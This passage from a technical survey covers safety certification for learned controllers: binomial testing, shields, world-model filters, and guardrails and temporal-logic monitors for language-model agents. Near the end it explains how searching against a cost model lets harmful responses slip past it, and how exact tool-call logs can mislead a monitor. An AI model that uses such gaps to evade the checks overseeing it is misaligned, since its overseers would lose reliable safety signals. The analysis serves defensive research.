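The left-hand side is the probability of at most $k$ failures if the true rate is $\epsilon$. Lin and Bansal derive the rule both from conformal prediction and from scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. Tabbara and colleagues' second stage leads to the same bound, so it amounts to counting failures. The better of their two five-critic ensembles failed in two of 50 runs, so its violation rate is at most about 12% with 95% confidence.

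A test that allows no failures often rejects good policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 runs. The tester can allow some failures by planning a longer test:

| Violations allowed | Runs needed to support a rate below 1% | Chance that a policy with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
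| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The tester has to choose the row before starting, because extending a failed test until it passes would give a bad policy more than a 5% chance of approval. Testing several policies and keeping one that passes has the same effect. If five policies each have a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes its own 299-run test is about 22%, so a policy chosen this way needs a new test.

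The result applies only to the tested policy under the tested conditions. Retraining the task policy, changing the switch's threshold or doubling the length of the runs invalidates it. A test in simulation also leaves out any difference between the simulator and the real system. Even under the right conditions, the violations may all come from a few starting states. If a robot always fails from one kind of start that makes up 0.5% of the test, and never from any other, it has a 22% chance of passing. Its overall failure rate is then below 1%, as claimed, but someone whose robot always starts there will see it fail every time.

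### How much of the safe set is left

Lin and Bansal apply the same counting to states. They sample states that a critic classifies as safe, simulate the backup policy from each one, and count the failures. A designer can then raise the critic's threshold until the remaining set is safe enough.

The test used three cars that have to avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. An earlier method, which accepted only sets with no failures among the samples, certified a set with a volume of 0.56 as 99.999% safe. Allowing some failures increased the volume to 0.81 and lowered the certified safety to 99.974%. The drop in safety was small because a few outliers had ruled out a large region that was mostly safe.

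If the critic is poor, raising the threshold may leave no states in the certified safe set. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) shows this by applying the correction to several critics at a required safety level of 99.9%. DeepReach learns from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation alone. The paper's method also trains the network on approximate margins, which it finds by simulating many random control sequences and keeping the best. The table gives the share of the state space that remains in the certified safe set.

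| System | State variables | DeepReach | With simulated margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus one parameter | 0% | 25% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71% | 94% |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 38% | 97% |

For the vertical drone, the true safe set is 26% of the state space, so the better critic lost almost none of it. DeepReach's estimates for the drone were so inaccurate that no threshold left a certifiable set. DeepReach did better on the system with 40 state variables than on the drone, so the number of variables did not determine the result.

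Feng and colleagues also used the racing car's critic as a safety filter. With the filter, the car completed 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision, while the task policy alone crashed every time. The improvement is clear, but 30 runs are only enough to support the claim that the collision rate is below about 10%. The 99.9% figure does not apply to the filtered policy, because it describes states from which the backup policy has full control, and the filtered policy visits its own distribution of states.

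### Covering every policy that a shield admits

A task policy changes throughout training, and testing it with 299 runs after every update would be impractical. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published robust shields in June 2026 that avoid repeated tests because the guarantee covers every policy the shield allows. These shields are based on the worst transition probabilities within ranges learned from samples.

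The ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the same binomial probabilities as the direct test. Suppose a wet delivery robot has driven around the electrical room 50 times without drifting in. If the true risk is 2% per trip, a run of 50 safe trips has a 36% chance of occurring. A shield that used the observed frequency of zero would treat the route as risk-free, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data extends up to 7.1%.

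All the ranges have to hold at once, so the designer divides the permitted error probability among them. With 100 states and four actions, there are up to 40,000 possible transitions, and an overall confidence of 95% allows each range an error probability of about one in 800,000. Each range widens only logarithmically as its permitted error probability shrinks. If a transition never occurs in 20,000 samples, the upper limit of its range is 0.07%, about four times the limit for a single range at 95% confidence.

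But the upper limit on the probability of an unseen transition never reaches zero. If the data cannot exclude a 0.07% chance of jumping straight to an unsafe state at each step, the worst-case risk over 1,000 steps is about 51%. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore needs extra information. In one version, the designer knows which transitions are possible. In the other, the designer assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. The shield can then exclude unseen transitions once the lower limits for the observed ones add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$. In the example with 40,000 transitions, an action that always led to the same state would need about 1,420 samples for $p_{\min}=0.01$. Assuming this value also rules out failures that happen once in 1,000 attempts, without evidence from the data.

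In the experiments, a simulator could produce samples from any state and action. With few samples, the point-estimate shields that missed the safety requirement often earned more reward than the robust shields. With more samples, the robust shields' reward approached that of ProbShield with exact probabilities. The 15 test episodes per training run add little evidence of safety, because even 15 episodes without a violation are evidence only that the violation rate is below 18%.

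The broader guarantee requires far more data than a direct test. Sampling each of 400 state-action pairs 20,000 times requires 8 million transitions, whereas 299 runs of 200 steps use about 60,000. The robust shield can guide a policy from the start of training, but only if the part of the state relevant to safety has few enough possible values to list.

### Rare failures and the number of samples

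A common objection to sampling is that it can miss the failures that matter most. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, make this precise for finding all the states a system can reach after time $T$. An estimate that covers 99% of the outcomes may still leave out a region far from the rest, where the system could crash.

They prove a lower bound on the number of independent samples needed to avoid this. Let $n$ be the number of state variables and $R$ the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states. Let $L$ limit how quickly nearby runs can move apart. To keep the estimate within a distance $r$ of the true set with confidence $1-\delta$, any method needs at least

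$$\frac{e^{nLT}R^n}{2^{n+1}r^n}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

samples in the worst case. With $LT=1$, $R=10r$ and 95% confidence, this is about 210 samples for two state variables, 7 million for six, and 46 trillion for twelve. The bound already assumes that the set of starting states has no thin spikes and that every part of it has a reasonable chance of being sampled. Without such conditions, no number of samples would be enough.

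The bound does not apply to a direct test of the violation rate. That test estimates a single number, so 299 runs are enough whether the robot has two state variables or 40. However, it cannot locate the dangerous region, and it needs more runs as the permitted rate falls. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a violation, and for a rate below one in a million it takes about 3 million. That many runs may be possible in simulation but rarely are on a physical robot.

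Choosing samples deliberately helps to some extent. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms and compared random starting states with ones chosen to reveal uncovered regions. In their fitted trends, halving the error for an arm with four state variables took about 12 times as many random samples, or 7 times as many chosen ones. With eight state variables, those figures rose to about 65 and 23. The proof covers only independent samples, but in these tests the increase needed to halve the error also grew with dimension for chosen samples.

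*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses samples to correct a critic as well as to check it. The method picks states near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, simulates the policy from them, and updates the critic. Ordinary conformal guarantees do not apply, because each sample depends on earlier results. The method relies instead on a compression theorem, under which a model is likely to work on new data if the learner can reach it from a few of the available data points. The researchers use a separate calibration set to check whether the sampling rule finds the critic's actual errors.

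The active method was tested on a simulated race between two drones, with only two to four of the 12 state variables allowed to vary. Successful runs took at most about 220 simulations, including those in the calibration set. The error bound was about 10% with two variables and 21% with four. Lin and Bansal's method reached bounds of 0.3% to 1.5% in the same settings when it used the most samples. The two methods' bounds are not fully comparable, because the active method's bound also counts safe states classified as unsafe.

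Most of the looseness comes from the separate calibration set, which accounts for 20 of the 21 percentage points with four variables. Choosing states at random instead of near the boundary took a similar number of samples and gave a similar bound, but the final set was less accurate. Active sampling therefore improved the critic more than the guarantee. A designer could use active sampling to correct the critic and then test the finished policy separately.

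### What each method certifies

| Method | What the guarantee says | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal calibration of the critic | The lowered critic does not overstate the margin in a chosen share of states, such as 95% | The same backup policy and the same distribution of states |
| Sampling a safe set | The backup policy stays safe from a chosen share of the states in the set, such as 99.9% | The same backup policy and the same distribution over the set |
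| Direct test of the final policy | At most a chosen share of runs contain a violation, such as 1% | The same complete policy, starting conditions and run length |
| Robust shield | Every policy that the shield admits stays within the permitted violation probability | Unchanged transition probabilities, and knowledge of which transitions are possible or of their minimum probability |

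## When the states or the safety labels are themselves learned

Proofs and sampling tests both need a reliable way to tell whether a run broke the safety rule. Often a neural network has to decide from a robot's camera image whether a state is unsafe, and a language model's answers are usually scored for harm by another model. The critic learns to predict these labels, so if the labels are wrong, the critic can be wrong about safety even when it predicts them perfectly.

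Let $V$ be the event that a run really breaks the rule and $L$ the event that the label reports a violation. Then

$$\Pr(V)\le\Pr(L)+\Pr(V\text{ and not }L)$$

An exact critic, a risk budget or a certificate limits only $\Pr(L)$. Suppose the delivery robot's moisture sensor misses one splash in five. The robot takes the short way, driving around the electrical room when the sensor reads "wet" and through it otherwise. The labels show a violation in $0.1\times0.8\times0.02=0.16\%$ of runs. In another $0.1\times0.2=2\%$, the robot drives through the room while wet and the violation goes unlabelled, so the true rate is 2.16%. More data from this sensor only brings the critic's estimate closer to 0.16%. The robot would pass a 299-run test that relies on the same sensor 62% of the time, but would pass one with a reliable sensor only about once in 700 attempts.

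Learned states cause a separate problem because a network that compresses images may give two situations the same internal representation even when one is far more dangerous. The critic can then learn only their average risk. Safety filters for camera-driven robots often have both problems. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how their margin is a classifier trained on images labelled as failures, and how the critic learns from that classifier inside a learned model of the world.

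### Approximate model-based shielding

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli developed approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) for agents that see only images. It uses DreamerV3, a world model that compresses the images and actions so far into a latent state, a vector of numbers from which it predicts the next latent state and the reward. AMBS adds a cost predictor, which learns to output 0 for states that satisfy the rule and a fixed cost $C$ for states that break it. Before each action, the shield does the following:

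1. It simulates the proposed action in the world model and then follows the task policy, for 15 steps in total. It repeats this 512 times.
2. It adds up the predicted costs of each simulated run, with discounting. A safety critic estimates the cost still to come after the last step, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps without a longer simulation, in which model errors would accumulate.
3. It counts a simulated run as safe if the total is below $\gamma^{29}C$, the cost of a single violation at step 30.
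4. It accepts the action if the share of safe runs lies in the interval $[1-\Delta+\epsilon,\,1]$, and otherwise calls the backup policy.

Here $\Delta$ is the permitted violation probability and $\epsilon$ the largest error expected in the estimate. The experiments used $\Delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.09$, so at least 99% of the simulated runs had to be safe, meaning at most five of 512 could fail. If the estimate is within 0.09 of the truth, an accepted action has a violation probability of at most 10%.

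Sampling error is a minor concern at these settings. If an action had a 5% risk in the world model, the chance of seeing five or fewer failures would be less than one in a million. The world model is the weaker part, because the simulation lemma requires its predictions to be within $0.09/30=0.003$ of the true probabilities at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli show that DreamerV3's training objective reduces an upper bound on this distance, but they do not measure how small it becomes.

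The critic can also cause dangerous runs to be classified as safe. It predicts an average cost, which step 3 compares with a threshold to classify each run as safe or unsafe. With $\gamma=0.997$, the value in their later experiments, the threshold is about $0.917\,C$. A simulated run that ends in a state with a 90% chance of an immediate violation has an expected cost of $0.9\,C$, so it counts as safe. Averaging the critic's estimates over all 512 runs would avoid this. To prevent excessive caution, AMBS also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which makes underestimates more likely.

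Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games that come with a safety label for each state, so the results reflect errors in the world model and the critic but not in learned labels. The table gives the number of violations during 10 million training steps.

| Game | DreamerV3 alone | DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | DreamerV3 with AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
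| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

AMBS reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with DreamerV3 alone, and its best scores were similar or higher. Each method ran only once per game, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. On Enduro, two agents with no safety mechanism had fewer violations than AMBS.

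### RECREG on Seaquest

AMBS simulates the task policy after the proposed action, while the image-based version of RECREG simulates the backup policy. Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen, under two temporal-logic rules:

- The rescue rule requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never to run out of oxygen and never to be hit. Its automaton has five states.
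- The deadline rule is the earlier one about surfacing within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

During training, ordinary code runs the automaton and records a cost whenever it reaches an accepting state. The world model has a recurrent memory, so its cost predictor can learn to track the rule without the automaton state as an input. The shield's lookahead is 30 steps for the rescue rule and 50 for the deadline rule, and it accepts an action if the estimated risk is at most 1%. This limit is the same at every step, so over an episode of up to 27,000 steps the limits can add up to 270, and RECREG's theorem guarantees nothing here.

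The next table gives the average score and violation rate over five training runs. The rates appear to be violations per 10,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are constrained methods that do not use a world model.

| Method | Rescue rule: score | Rescue rule: violations | Deadline rule: score | Deadline rule: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
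| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 506 | 25.6 | 80 | 16.8 |
| CPO | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

RECREG had 86% fewer violations than DreamerV3 alone on the deadline rule, but only 16% fewer on the rescue rule, a reduction little larger than the standard error. Good play already satisfies most of the rescue rule, so the shield had less to correct. AMBS had slightly fewer violations than RECREG on both rules, and RECREG scored higher, but five runs are too few to establish either difference.

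The two shields also performed similarly on robot navigation from camera images. On the simplest of three tasks, RECREG reduced the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, while the average return fell from 22.2 to 17.3.

### Dangers that a camera cannot show

A world model trained on images may have no information about the quantity that matters for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied this with a robot arm on two cooking tasks.

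In one task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. An infrared camera supplied the labels. The researchers used 180 recorded lifts to train one world model on ordinary colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. They then trained a safety critic and a backup policy in each model. The safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with infrared images, but left it on the hotplate in 85% of trials with colour images alone.

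The colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but its backup policy then failed to lift the pan. In one recorded lift that was safe, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. Training a backup policy on such predictions does little to favour lifting.

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. A camera can detect a spill but not whether the bottle is full. The researchers tilted a full bottle 50 times. The colour-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one, while a model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once.

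Missing information explains only part of this. Half of the training runs used an empty bottle, so for a movement that always spills a full one, the best prediction from images alone would be about 50%. Many of the model's predictions were far below that.

Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy for each task. For the wax, they trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. For the rice, they set the rejection threshold by conformal calibration, allowing about 12% of spills to get through. The colour-only controller then rejected any movement with a predicted risk above 2%, while the controller with touch accepted risks up to 24%. Both spilled rice in 14% of runs with a full bottle. With an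 empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the controller with touch allowed pouring in 60% of runs and the colour-only controller in 18%.

### "Almost surely safe" language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can model the process as a CMDP. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A cost model, itself a trained language model, gives the partial response a safety cost $c_t\ge0$ at each step. The total discounted cost must not exceed a budget $d$. A separate task cost measures how unhelpful the finished response is.

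Their method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ compensates for the discount, so $z_t$ becomes negative exactly when the discounted total exceeds $d$. The method then replaces the task cost with an infinite cost whenever $z_t\le0$, so any policy with a positive probability of using up the budget has an infinite expected cost. The main theorem is therefore that if the best policy for the modified problem has a finite expected cost, it keeps every response within the budget almost surely (with probability 1).

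The theorem requires non-negative safety costs, some technical continuity conditions, and at least one policy that can stay within the budget for the given prompt. It also assumes that the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token, preserve all the information that determines future tokens and costs.

InferenceGuard only approximates this best policy. Its critic is a small network that takes the hidden states and the remaining budget. One output estimates whether the finished response will stay within the budget, and the other estimates its task cost. Ji and colleagues train the critic on five responses per prompt from the unmodified language model, so its estimates assume that this model, rather than the best policy, will write the rest of the response.

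At run time, the method samples several blocks of tokens as possible continuations and keeps the ones with the best scores. It gives a continuation a large penalty if the critic estimates that its chance of staying within the budget is 50% or less. The penalty has to be finite in practice. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, the best policy could accept a 0.4% chance of exceeding the budget to lower the task cost by 5.

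The test used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of 37,400 training and 3,400 test examples, with a budget of 10. Beaver-7B-v3, which had previous safety training, stayed within the budget on 100% of prompts, and Alpaca-7B, which had none, on 91.04%. For each model, this was the highest rate of all the methods compared, but the Alpaca result shows that the theorem's guarantee does not hold for the approximation.

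The "almost surely" guarantee applies only to the total cost that the cost model assigns to a response. If the cost model assigns a harmful response a cost of zero, that response counts as safe under the theorem. The experiments cannot reveal such mistakes, because they use the same cost model to guide the search and to judge which responses are safe.

Searching for responses with low costs can also concentrate the cost model's mistakes. Suppose 90% of a language model's responses to a difficult prompt are harmful, and the cost model recognises 95% of the harmful ones and never rejects a harmless one. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts all 100 harmless ones and 45 of the 900 harmful ones. If the method returns one of the accepted responses at random, its safety rate as measured by the cost model is 100%, but 31% of the responses it returns are harmful. That share would be higher if the method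 favoured more helpful responses and the harmful ones scored better on helpfulness. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

### Agents that act through language

When a language model books flights or drives a car, a designer can sometimes measure the consequences of its text directly. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines safety by these outcomes instead of by judgments about the text. For a shopping assistant, the safety margin could be the user's bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. The critic is a language model trained with the discounted margin equation, and a backup policy acts whenever the critic's estimate is zero or negative. Most guardrails for language models refuse instead, which can be dangerous if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle.

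The tests covered simulated driving, online shopping and advice to human drivers. The critic detected danger more accurately than guardrails trained on judgments about text, with no loss in task performance, and the same guardrail could protect different language models. The simulators record collisions and bank balances exactly, so the tests did not include label error. The undiscounted equation also averages the future margin over random outcomes, which can hide failures.

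Temporal-logic rules, such as "never issue a refund before checking the customer's identity", suit agents that act through tool calls, because each call leaves an exact record. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which uses an SMT solver to enforce such rules while the language model is still writing the call. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action against the events recorded so far, with one solver query per decision. *LogicGuard* (2025) applies a temporal-logic critic to language-model agents in physical or simulated environments, with rules for good performance as well as safety.

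Agent-C and VIGIL check the rule itself and need no learned estimate of risk. That works well when blocking the last forbidden call prevents the violation. It does not help an agent that has to delete a customer's data by Friday but gave up its access on Thursday, because by then no permitted call can satisfy the rule. Preventing this requires predicting, before the agent gives up access, that doing so will make the deadline impossible to meet. An exact record can also be a poor safety label, since an entry for an identity check shows that the tool ran but does not establish that the customer was genuine.

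### Testing the label separately from the critic

Errors can begin with the formula. Goodall and Belardinelli give the rule for a navigation task with hazards and vases as $\Box\,\neg(\text{hazard}\wedge\text{vase})$, which forbids only touching both at once. Their formula for the rescue rule in Seaquest begins with

$$\Box\big((\text{surface}\wedge\text{next}\,\neg\,\text{surface})\rightarrow\Box(\text{surface}\rightarrow\text{diver})\big)$$

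This is meant to apply when the submarine next comes up. But "always" includes the present moment, so a submarine that leaves the surface without a diver has already broken the rule. The experiments may have used the intended rules, but a critic trained on either formula as printed would learn the wrong rule. A designer can catch such mistakes by testing the automaton on a few short, hand-written runs whose correct verdicts are obvious.

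A designer can also test whether the observations contain the information needed to determine the label. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the label from the world model's encoding of an observation. They then estimate the mutual information, which is how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the label. In the wax task, colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images about 80%. The classifier's accuracy understates this difference, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because a classifier can be right most of the time when most states are safe.

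This test is not enough when the danger lies in the future. In the rice task, colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty, since a spill is easy to see once it has happened. Kim and colleagues therefore also had each world model predict 16 steps ahead from recorded runs and compared its predicted labels with the real ones. Both rice models were correct about 98% of the time. When they disagreed, however, the model with touch was correct three times as often as the colour-only model, so a designer should examine the disagreements separately.

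A useful warning signal also has to change before the failure. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They found no evidence that its scores rose during the 40 steps before a collision. Adding CLIP to the training of simulated cars still reduced the share of episodes with very high collision costs from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic, but it increased the share from 14.0% to 32.7% in the lightest traffic.

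An improvement in safety is therefore weak evidence that a signal detects danger. CLIP acted mainly through a bonus added to the reward, and the cars may have become safer partly by doing less. In dense traffic, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no collision cost but a very low return, compared with 5.2% without it.

The most direct check is to have a trusted judge, such as a person or a better sensor, grade runs of the finished policy. The 299-run test then works no matter how inaccurate the learned label is. The runs must come from the finished policy because selection changes how often the label's mistakes matter, as in the language-model example.

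When the judge finds a violation, the designer can compare it with the label and the critic's earlier score. If the label recorded the violation but the critic had scored the action as low risk, the critic needs more training. If the label missed the violation, the label has to be fixed first. For the delivery robot with the unreliable moisture sensor, the label misses about 93% of the real violations, and retraining the critic on the same labels would prevent none of these.
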